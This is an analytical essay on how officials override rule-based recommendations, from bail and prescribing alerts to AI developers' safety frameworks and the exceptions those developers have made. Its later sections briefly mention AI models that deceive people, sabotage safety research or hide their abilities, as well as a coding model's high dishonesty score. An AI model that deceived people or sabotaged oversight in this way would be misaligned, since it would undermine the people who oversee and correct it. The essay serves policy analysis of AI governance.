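The bail section requires written reasons only at a later stage. Defendants who can't pay bail earn $100 in credit for each day in jail, so someone with bail of $1,000 is normally due for release after ten days. A judge who refuses that release because the defendant might flee or is dangerous must give the reasons in a written order. Another section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes creates a similar duty for some drug charges. The version of the bail section in force in January 2025 still requires written reasons only for refusing release under bail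 credit.

The law's wording also makes it easy for judges to supply a reason. The default applies only if the defendant poses a low or moderate risk, and the 2011 text doesn't say that the tool's score determines the risk level. Under a literal reading, a judge who says "flight risk" is finding that the default doesn't apply, rather than departing from the law.

### The effect faded

The law professor Megan Stevenson studied releases after the law took effect. The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain was gone by the start of 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). Stevenson told the outlet that judges were "going back to their prior ways".

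The share of people who got out of jail before trial changed much less. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that it rose from 63% to 67% among low- and moderate-risk defendants, although it would have reached 100% if judges had always followed the default of release without money bail. The change was smaller because many of the people who no longer had to pay bail would have paid it and gone home anyway. The median judge overrode the default for 63% of these defendants. In New York, judges overrode release recommendations that often only in violent felony cases.

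Kentucky switched to a different risk tool in July 2013, which may explain part of the later decline in the default's effect. But the default was still in the law during that decline. In the antibiotic trial, by contrast, the effect of written reasons faded after the researchers had switched off the prompts.

### Advice without new information

Albright used Kentucky's introduction of its default to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it. Pretrial officers were already scoring defendants from 0 to 24 and could tell judges whether the result was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). The law kept the same scoring but added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. About 90% of cases qualified, but judges had been granting such release in only 32%.

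The main estimate compares defendants just below and just above the cut-off.

1. After the law, defendants with a score of 13 were 12.7 percentage points more likely than those with a score of 14 to get release without money bail.
2. Part of that gap was already there. Before the law it was 6.5 points, because judges heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and more people in the second group had felony convictions.
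3. Subtracting the old gap leaves 6.2 points. Only 16% of people scoring 14 got this kind of release, so the recommendation raised the rate by about 40%.
4. The law also made judges consider risk levels, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases. Correcting for the rest could lower the effect to 4.6 points, or about 30%.

This method gives the April 2025 version's estimate of 30% to 40% for marginal cases. The estimate in a version from a year earlier was 50%. The newer range covers uncertainty about the fourth step but not chance variation in the data, and the period before the law was less than three months long, so the true effect could well be outside that range.

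Release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points among people charged with misdemeanours who had a score of zero. Judges need little help from a tool to see that these defendants are low risk, so the recommendation must have changed something other than their predictions.

Albright thinks the default changed who gets blamed. If a judge follows it and the defendant commits a crime, some of the blame may go to the legislature, as she explains in McKay (2025), *Who decides?* In McLaughlin and Spiess's terms, this reduces the judge's own loss from a harmful release, so the judge tolerates more risk. Albright also cites reports of New York judges announcing in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

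The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Under the statute, courts "shall" release these defendants, so some judges may have obeyed it whatever they thought about blame.

### Race

The March 2024 version, Albright (2024), also includes results by race, which the 2025 version leaves out. Before the law, Black and white defendants at the low and moderate levels had similar chances of release without money bail. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to be released this way, because their scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

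About three-quarters of the difference in the recommendation's effect disappeared when Albright allowed each judge to have a separate response to the law, so most of it came from differences between judges. Judges with a larger share of Black defendants followed the recommendation less for everyone, and a judge whose share was 10 points higher responded 4.1 points less. Albright suggests that the default may give judges less political cover in racially mixed places. But the relationship was no longer statistically significant after she accounted for whether a county was rural, so the explanation could be some other difference between urban and rural counties.

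A duty to explain each decision is a poor way to find a gap like this. Even if every judge gave the same kind of reason for Black and white defendants, the state as a whole would still treat them differently. Kentucky would have to compare judges' override rates to find the gap, which is feasible because one pretrial agency serves all 120 counties.

### What the spoken reason added

Kentucky's experience can't show how much the duty to give a reason contributed, because the default and the duty both applied to low- and moderate-risk cases and neither applied to high-risk cases. Albright's comparison of scores of 13 and 14 therefore measures the combined effect of the default and the duty.

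Saying two words on the phone takes almost no effort, so the default probably accounts for most of the effect. Some judges may still have disliked justifying themselves to a court officer, at least until they learned that "flight risk" was enough. That could explain why the effect faded, but nobody has tested it. A state could measure the separate effect of the duty to give reasons by introducing the default in every court and the duty in only some.

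### Sentencing

Federal judges in the United States have a much heavier duty to give reasons when they sentence people. Sentencing guidelines combine the seriousness of the offence with the person's criminal record to produce a range of months in prison. The range reflects punishment as well as risk, so the terms "protective" and "permissive" only loosely describe departures from it.

Federal law requires judges to state their reasons in court for every sentence, so following the guidelines saves a judge less work than dismissing a prompt saves a doctor. If a sentence is outside the guideline range, the judge must also write a specific reason on a form that goes to the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines. An appeals court can send a case back if the explanation is inadequate. In *Gall v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court said that a major departure needs a more significant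 justification than a minor one.

Federal judges have had to give reasons since the sentencing guidelines took effect in 1987, but the number of departures has risen and fallen. In 2003, Congress told appeals courts to review departures more strictly, and departures that prosecutors had not requested became rarer. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory and required appeals courts to be more deferential, and departures that prosecutors had not requested became more common. Fewer than half of federal sentences now fall within the guideline range.

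The duty to give reasons can't explain these swings, since it applied throughout. Whether a higher court will reject a reason seems to matter more. But other legal changes may also have contributed, because Congress narrowed the permitted grounds for departures in 2003, and *Booker* freed judges from having to follow the range.

### Bank ratings

The European Union's Capital Requirements Regulation (2013) places a different kind of duty on banks that use their own models to rate borrowers. These ratings help determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Banks must set out in advance when staff may override a model's inputs or outputs and who approves the overrides. They must record each override and the person responsible, then analyse how the borrowers with changed ratings performed, both overall and separately for each person responsible.

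Unlike Virginia's bail rule, the regulation treats a changed input as an override. It also puts more weight on results than on explanations. Results are easier to check for a rating than for a loan decision. If an analyst marks down an existing borrower, the borrower usually keeps the loan, and the bank can see whether the borrower defaults. Protective overrides of ratings can therefore be checked against outcomes, unlike decisions to refuse a loan or detain a defendant.

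### Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. A clerk asked each person questions from a computer, and the software scored each answer from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and rights. The software assigned 2% of people to the first profile, 65% to the second and 33% to the third, according to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin.

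*Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how clerks could change a profile, but the software recorded each change and they were supposed to type a justification. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that clerks changed fewer than 1 in 100 profiles.

Clerks left the profiles alone even though, in a government evaluation described in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Having to type a justification was probably only one of the obstacles. HIIG notes that the rules made it hard to change someone's category. The ministry also refused to publish the algorithm until a court ruled against it in 2016, so clerks may have had to dispute a score without knowing how the software had calculated it.

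The number of overrides may also understate how much discretion clerks used. Clerks entered the interview answers, and one question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers. A clerk who wanted a different profile could have picked a different answer without having to justify an override.

### What doctors type

The value of requiring a reason also depends on what people write. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* examines 560 reasons that 50 doctors typed during three pilot studies in Chicago in 2019. The prompts covered opioids, risky prescriptions for older patients, and PSA and urine tests that older patients probably didn't need. They worked like the prompts in the antibiotic trial, including the note about a missing justification.

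The average reason was 29 characters long, about the length of one doctor's entry, "has tried 4 other therapies". In most reasons, doctors named a diagnosis or symptom, added a detail about the case, or noted that they had talked to the patient. Some reasons were a single word, such as "anxiety", "edema" or "discussed". Others were generic, most often a claim that the benefits outweighed the risk.

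In about 36% of encounters, the doctors typed no reason and let the record show that they hadn't given one. They gave reasons for 76% of opioid alerts, 42% of alerts about risky prescriptions and 21% of alerts about tests. The note in the record evidently didn't worry many of them, perhaps because they doubted that any colleague would read it.

Three physicians rated the reasons and judged 65% to be of uncertain clinical appropriateness. They had to discuss 70% of the entries because they initially disagreed. This suggests that a reader can seldom judge a decision from the typed reason alone. The 65% doesn't measure how many decisions were doubtful, because the raters saw only the typed text, while a colleague with the whole record could have seen the patient's history and other drugs.

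The raters judged the reasons appropriate more often for tests than for opioids, and doctors also left the box empty most often for tests. Doctors with a good reason for a test may have typed it while the others left the box empty, in which case an auditor could learn more from the empty boxes than from the reasons.

### Menus and stock phrases

When drug alerts offer a menu of reasons instead of a text box, doctors don't always choose a true one. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), Slight and colleagues checked doctors' reasons for overriding drug interaction alerts against patients' charts. Doctors had promised to monitor the patient as recommended in 121 of the appropriate overrides, but the charts showed that they had done so in only 43 (36%). Some doctors also said the patient had already taken the two drugs together, though the records contained no evidence of it. Charts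 can miss monitoring done elsewhere, but probably not in two-thirds of cases. Busy doctors may promise to monitor because it is the quickest way past the alert.

Courts also use stock phrases. In *Yağcı and Sargın v. Turkey* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights criticised a Turkish court for repeatedly extending two politicians' detention in almost identical words about the nature of the offence and the state of the evidence. It ruled that the detention had violated their rights, about five years after they were released. A 2016 study of ten EU countries by Fair Trials, a campaign group, found that formulaic reasons for pretrial detention were common. Some of the reasons cited most often on the American sentencing forms repeat the statute's words about the nature of the offence and the history of the defendant.

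A judge can think hard about a case and still write a stock phrase, particularly one that appeal courts have accepted before. But the phrase gives a reviewer nothing to check. It also doesn't bind the judge to the commitment Schauer describes, because "the nature of the offence" can support a different result in the next similar case.

### Reasons as audit data

Even short or insincere reasons can be useful when many are read together. The review of the Chicago pilots recommends reading them soon after a new alert goes live to find faults in its design. If many doctors justify a urine test with the same legitimate symptom, the hospital can program the alert not to appear for patients with that symptom. Some of the Chicago alerts about tests would never have appeared if the patient's list of diagnoses had included a relevant one. The alert can also warn against common poor reasons.

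In a larger example, the federal probation system could use what Cohen and colleagues learned from officers' written reasons to improve its forms and training, even if some officers had left out their real motives.

These data come only from cases in which the tool gave advice and somebody departed from it. The Chicago review acknowledges that typed reasons can't reveal alerts that should have appeared but didn't. They also can't reveal cases in which someone followed bad advice. An agency that wants to fix its rule therefore also needs to examine a sample of decisions without overrides.

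The review also suggests using reasons to assess individual doctors, since some may consistently justify their decisions well and others badly. Reasons could help because outcomes alone are noisy. Suppose a bank has 100 equally good loan officers who each make 40 permissive overrides a year, and each of those loans has a 10% chance of default. The average officer will have four defaults, but about four of the 100 will have eight or more by chance. A manager who looked only at defaults might punish them. If she also reads the reasons, she may find that one officer keeps relying on customers' promises of new contracts, and she can check whether those contracts existed.

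That check against the file is essential because managers who grade only the text will reward officers who write well, and the rest will soon learn which phrases score highly. Slight and colleagues discovered the broken promises to monitor patients only by opening the charts.

### Readers, timing and refusal

The duties to give reasons vary in ways that should affect how well they work.

| Duty | Who receives the reason | When the official gives it | Who can refuse it |
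|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, first bail decision | Pretrial officer on the phone | While deciding | Nobody on the call |
| Clinic prompts | Colleagues who open the record | After choosing the drug or test | Nobody |
| Federal probation | Supervisor | Before the override takes effect | Supervisor |
| Federal sentencing | The parties, the Sentencing Commission and any appeals court | At sentencing, then on a form | Appeals court, if someone appeals |
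| EU bank ratings | Risk managers and regulators | When changing the rating | The person who approves overrides |

The power to reject a reason probably matters most, judging by the swings in federal sentencing and the fading effect in Kentucky, though that evidence is indirect. Garrett and Monahan note in *Judging Risk* that criminal justice lacks detailed rules on the use of risk assessment, including standards for judicial review. Without those standards, an appeals court has little basis for rejecting a reason for overriding a score.

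But a reviewer who can refuse overrides may not refuse the right ones. Supervisors approved the federal probation overrides that made the tool's predictions worse. A supervisor who fears blame only for missed dangers has the same bias as the officer and is likely to accept a cautious reason. An institution would do better to choose a reviewer who can see the file and is accountable for overestimating risk as well as for missing dangers.

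The timing of written reasons also matters, since the judges in Liu's study were less biased when they wrote before deciding. Kentucky's written order comes especially late, when the defendant may have been in jail for days or weeks. An early deadline helps most if somebody reads the reason before the override takes effect.

Some decisions may be too urgent to wait for a second opinion. For example, a judge who sets bail by phone at midnight can't easily consult a colleague. The court could let the decision stand overnight and have another judge read the reason in the morning, so a needless detention would last one night instead of several weeks.

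## What AI developers' safety policies say about exceptions

Unlike judges and probation officers, who override rules that somebody else wrote, the companies that build the most advanced AI models write their own safety rules. The executives who decide on exceptions can usually get the rules changed as well.

In a safety framework, a company lists the model abilities that would worry it, such as being able to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each would require. It then tests new models for those abilities. Deciding on safeguards in advance should help, because a company with a finished model and a rival close behind has strong reasons to conclude that its safeguards are good enough.

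### Four ways to release the same model

Suppose a company's policy requires strong safeguards before it releases any model that can carry out cyberattacks on its own. It has trained a model that seems to have this ability. The safeguards will take another three months, but the company wants to launch next week. It has four ways to do so.

- Make an exception. The chief executive accepts the risk and releases the model despite the policy.
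- Judge that the threshold is not met. Staff conclude that the tests overstated what the model can do.
- Use a competitor clause. A rival has released a similar model with weaker safeguards, and the policy relaxes its requirements when that happens.
- Rewrite the policy. The new version sets a higher threshold or asks for less.

A company can release the same model by reinterpreting its test results, using an exception in its safety policy, or rewriting the policy, but only the exception looks like an override. Reinterpreting test results is much like what the pretrial officer did when revisiting the employment answer in borderline cases. Departures under a competitor clause are policy overrides, since the policy itself prescribes them. If the company rewrites the policy, the release no longer departs from it. Anyone who counted only exceptions would miss the other two routes and could conclude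 that the company always follows its rules.

These are all ways of being less cautious. Being more cautious is simpler, because safety frameworks don't require a company to release a model. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it may pause development whenever it thinks that is appropriate, even if its policy doesn't require it. In November it paused the general release of new advanced models to improve safety (Eadicicco, 2026).

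### Anthropic

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company had promised to pause if it could not get the safeguards ready in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that unilateral promise.

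The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are more ambitious, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Most of Anthropic's release decisions therefore no longer have a fixed rule to override. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report covering its models' dangers, its safeguards, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They have to give an argument, but the policy doesn't specify which arguments are good enough.

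Two promises to delay remain. Both concern what the policy calls "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could automate AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until it at least matches them.

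Neither promise applies if one careless competitor is close behind. That situation seems likely, and it is the one where a promise would matter most. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Both promises also depend on Anthropic deciding that a model is highly capable. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, which together count as a 9-fold increase. At double the pace, two years of progress would fit into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

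The July version clarifies how the doubling test applies when progress from other sources slows. Suppose the yearly increase would have fallen to 3-fold without AI's help, but AI keeps it at 9-fold. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but the test is not met because overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of a dramatic acceleration. That reason is sensible, but the clarification also settles a possible future dispute in favour of fewer obligations. The company concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

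How soon Anthropic gives a written reason depends on the decision. When it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, it publishes a risk analysis. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to do so after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks. If it departs from safeguards described in a Risk Report, it can generally wait to explain this until the next report, which may be months later.

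At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, and the public sees a redacted version. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the board, receive the report after the two executives have approved it. Outside review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or if the trust asks for a review. Reviewers then have 30 days to comment, so their criticism can arrive after the decision. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. That check could reveal a missing report, but it doesn't cover whether the company's judgments were right.

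Under Anthropic's policy, the two executives can accept a risk without anyone else's approval unless the argument for going ahead relies heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk, meaning that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. In that case, the board and the trust must also approve the Risk Report.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has less flexible rules for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches "High" capability in any of these areas, OpenAI will not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, and will halt further development until it has specified them.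 Because OpenAI writes the specification, it controls when the halt can end.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without consulting them. The board can reverse a decision.

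An executive who releases a model against the group's advice is like a judge who rejects a pretrial officer's recommendation. OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, but the framework doesn't separately require the executive to tell the group why its advice was wrong. For major releases, the company publishes its reasons for going ahead, possibly in summary. Employees can also ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, so they could notice if the company ignored it.

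OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how, in November 2026, the company began giving four organisations, including the evaluation group METR, a role in assessing its models and safeguards from the inside. Outsiders may soon see more as a result. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership still makes the final decision.

Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold takes some judgment. OpenAI sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have crossed one, but the advisory group also considers other evidence, such as how reliable the tests were, and can ask for a more detailed study. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. This caution makes sense because a test shows only what testers managed to get the model to do,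 and users may later get it to do more.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Publish a case for the risks it accepts; delay highly capable models in two competitive situations | Strong safeguards before releasing a High model; no further development of a Critical one until a safeguard standard exists |
| Who decides on departures | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate |
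| Possible direction | Protective or permissive | Protective or permissive |
| Written reason | At release for a much more capable model; afterwards for changed safeguards | Advisory group's reasons before the decision; published reasons for major releases |
| Who sees it | Board, trust and at least 200 staff; the public with redactions | Leadership; staff in summary if they ask; the public, possibly with redactions |
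| Who can block it | Board and trust, when the case relies heavily on marginal risk | Board, by reversing the decision |

### When a competitor is less careful

OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to show that they are.

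These conditions are stricter than a promise to match competitors, but they still allow safeguards to weaken gradually. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of 100 dangerous requests and a rival's stop 80. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 85 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk is more demanding, but each weakly protected model on the market makes it easier to meet, because an attacker could already use that model.

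OpenAI also tells its Safety Advisory Group to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when assessing whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's careless release could therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient without anyone invoking the competitor clause or making the special announcement it requires.

If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, its policy also requires the Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Together with the required approval from the board and the trust, these rules make the competitor argument the most closely controlled part of the policy.

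Whether a model crosses a risk threshold can depend on what competitors have released. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so a model could drop below the threshold if another company released one with the same ability. OpenAI measures a model's help with known biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's new model can't bring OpenAI's back under the High threshold. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind warned more generally that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

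A numerical limit leaves less room for interpretation. The August 2025 risk policy from xAI, Elon Musk's company, required its models to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK. An outsider could run the test to check whether a model meets that limit. But xAI chose both the test and the limit, and 50% is lenient.

### Rewriting the policy

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what has changed. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises on changes to the policy and the leadership decides, as with a release. The same executive can therefore make an exception to a rule or change the rule itself, although the board can step in.

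Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The April 2026 changes gave the trust power to demand an outside review, and several others mainly clarified the wording, so the number of versions alone doesn't show that the policy is getting weaker. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes recent changes to the policy, including new definitions of two thresholds. Readers can follow what happened, but they have to compare documents to work out whether each change made the company's obligations stricter or looser.

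Before OpenAI rewrote its safety policy in 2025, it had promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). The new version drops the "low" and "medium" levels and allows the release of models rated High if they have sufficient safeguards. This may loosen the rule less than it appears to, because the old version also took safeguards into account, by repeating the capability tests on the protected model. OpenAI now calls that approach flawed and prefers to assess each safeguard directly. Experts disagreed about the rewrite, and some praised its clearer risk categories.

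In August 2026, OpenAI announced another revision of its safety policy in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, after deciding that safeguards had to cover more of the training process. Revisions prompted by new dangers can make a policy stricter, so a ban on revisions would also have drawbacks.

### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

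A company would violate the law if it secretly weakened its published framework or broke a clear promise in it. A bad justification would still meet the law's requirements, because nobody has to approve the reason. The law also does little about a chief executive who accepts a risk under a framework that allows this, or about a doubtful judgment that a threshold isn't met, unless the company misleads the public about the danger.

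California's duty to justify changes may also apply to a different document from the one people debate. OpenAI names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the California law, and uses the *Preparedness Framework* for practices that can go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also handles the law's requirements in separate compliance documents. A company could therefore weaken voluntary promises that go beyond the law without changing its legal document, and California law would apparently not require it to justify the change.

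OpenAI's legal document covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which is far below the level of severe harm in its *Preparedness Framework*.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the safety duties in the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign must explain to the European Commission's AI Office why they consider the risks of each of their most advanced models acceptable. According to OpenAI's document, this justification also covers foreseeable conditions under which it might stop being valid. Signatories must also record how and why they change their safety frameworks.

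The European duty covers more than California's because a developer must give reasons for ordinary releases as well as exceptions. A company can't avoid it by deciding that a threshold isn't met or that a competitor is worse, since it must defend those conclusions too. The AI Act also lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model, so the Commission could in principle reject a company's reasons. But developers define for themselves what risk is acceptable, and the public may see only a summary. Models used only inside a company may also escape much of the scrutiny. OpenAI applies its legal framework to internal models only in certain cases, which involve the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

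New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will take effect in January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced the ban with an approach close to California's, based on published frameworks. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, which could reveal an exception that went wrong. An exception that caused no incident could go unnoticed, as could a lenient judgment about a threshold.

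### The case for discretion

Anthropic's main argument for flexibility is that nobody knows enough to write good fixed rules. When it loosened its testing requirements in 2024, it said that tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers or be too strict, and that its best tests changed often. Testing every three months had also led staff to test frequently instead of thoroughly. The company now considers lists of specific safeguards for future models "overly rigid". This argument is stronger for AI than for bail, because designers of a bail tool can study thousands of past defendants, while nobody has records of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a cut-off.

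Anthropic based the February 2026 rewrite on a different argument, about competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic (2026) also presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

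Critics reply that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the developer, so dropping the promise before then removes most of its value. If Anthropic had always meant to pause only if others did, it could have written that condition into the first version. The company answers that it always intended the policy to be a living document. But people outside the company, including those deciding whether to work there, may have relied on the promise as written.

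Every developer can also make the argument about competition, that its own pause would achieve nothing while the others continue. If they all accept it, none will pause. Anthropic recognises this problem and thinks the best solution is for outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers. A lone pause may do little good, depending on how far ahead the company is and whether others would follow. But the company making that judgment earns money if it concludes that a pause would not help.

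Another criticism is that the wording is vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, praises its structure but concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment", because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. One executive might consider a risk sufficiently minimised at a 1% chance of failure and another at 10%, and both could claim to have followed the policy. If a rule's recommendation is unclear, nobody can tell whether a decision overrode it.

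A safety policy can have an effect even if the company that wrote it can rewrite it. Employees can cite a published rule when they object, and Anthropic promises in its policy to protect those who report violations. A company also has to change a published rule in public, and the February rewrite shows that people notice. But a company can bear that embarrassment if the launch is valuable enough. A stronger protection is to give the power to refuse to someone who doesn't benefit from the launch, and neither company's policy gives that power to anyone outside the company.

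## Exceptions AI developers have made, and how far the evidence carries over

Since 2024, AI developers have made at least fourteen publicly documented decisions that were stricter than their safety policies, looser, or alleged to be looser. Few were overrides in the strict sense. Most were about whether a model had reached a threshold, what the policy meant, or whether to change the policy.

### Caution when tests were inconclusive

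In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. The safeguards were meant to stop people from stealing the model or using it to make biological and similar weapons. Anthropic said at the time that it had not determined whether Opus 4 required them, but that it could not rule this out because the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests.

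This was probably compliance, although it resembles a protective override. Anthropic noted in its announcement that the policy required the stricter standard for any model it had not shown to be far enough below the threshold.

The safeguards also had a gap that outsiders could not see. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logs that would have revealed the problem.

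Anthropic later had one of its models search the transcripts. Staff read the 62 flagged conversations that didn't come from its own teams or from deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Nobody seems to have decided to exempt the contractors, so this was a lapse, not an override. But anyone who classified the Opus 4 release in 2025 would have credited Anthropic with more protection than it had in place.

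OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT agent, a tool that carries out tasks for its user, is a better example of a protective override. OpenAI treated the tool as High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the tool could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reported in July that this was the first product OpenAI had put in that category. OpenAI later gave the same reason for treating GPT-5 as High.

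Both companies announced their caution at launch, and it did not stop either launch. The safeguards were ready, so the cautious classification was much less of a burden than a delay would have been. The nearest equivalent in a bail court is releasing a defendant under supervision.

Anthropic has also explained itself when its policy did not require it to. In February 2026, it published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, although it had determined that the model was below the threshold for such a report. It had promised to do this when it launched the previous model, because ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would have liked.

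### Shortfalls and changed rules

In October 2024, Anthropic reported four ways it had fallen short of its own policy. Staff had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced some tasks that the policy named. Some tests left out standard techniques for getting a model's best performance, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for.

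These departures were permissive but small. Anthropic judged that they had posed minimal risk and argued that the three extra days had improved the tests. This explanation may be right, but Anthropic gave it after the fact. The company also concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance, and the missed deadline led it to double the interval between tests to six months.

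A change Anthropic made in May 2025 is harder to defend. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, it amended a footnote so that its stricter security standard no longer had to protect against theft by "sophisticated insiders". Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been, but the company relaxed the standard just before it first had to meet it, and people who looked only at the release would have thought it was being cautious.

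Anthropic rewrote another threshold in May 2026. Its rule on new kinds of biological and chemical weapons had covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. According to The Next Web, the new rule covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August risk report, Anthropic found that its models did not meet the new threshold. It acknowledged that they may already significantly help people trying to make such weapons, which means they might well have met the old one.

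Anthropic said it made the change because the new wording better matches the threat it is worried about. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) accepts that replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries that the company will now look only at that one. Counting the February 2026 decision to drop its promise to pause, Anthropic has made three permissive changes to its own rules.

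### Disputed releases

Most accusations that a company broke its own rules come from campaigners. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks these accusations, and Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several.

The simplest case concerns xAI's 50% limit on dishonesty. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on the MASK test. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. Unless the policy exempted coding models, the release was a permissive override, and the clearest on record because the limit was numerical.

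When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the coding model as High capability in cybersecurity, again without definitive evidence. Its framework tied that level to safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place and had therefore broken California's new law.

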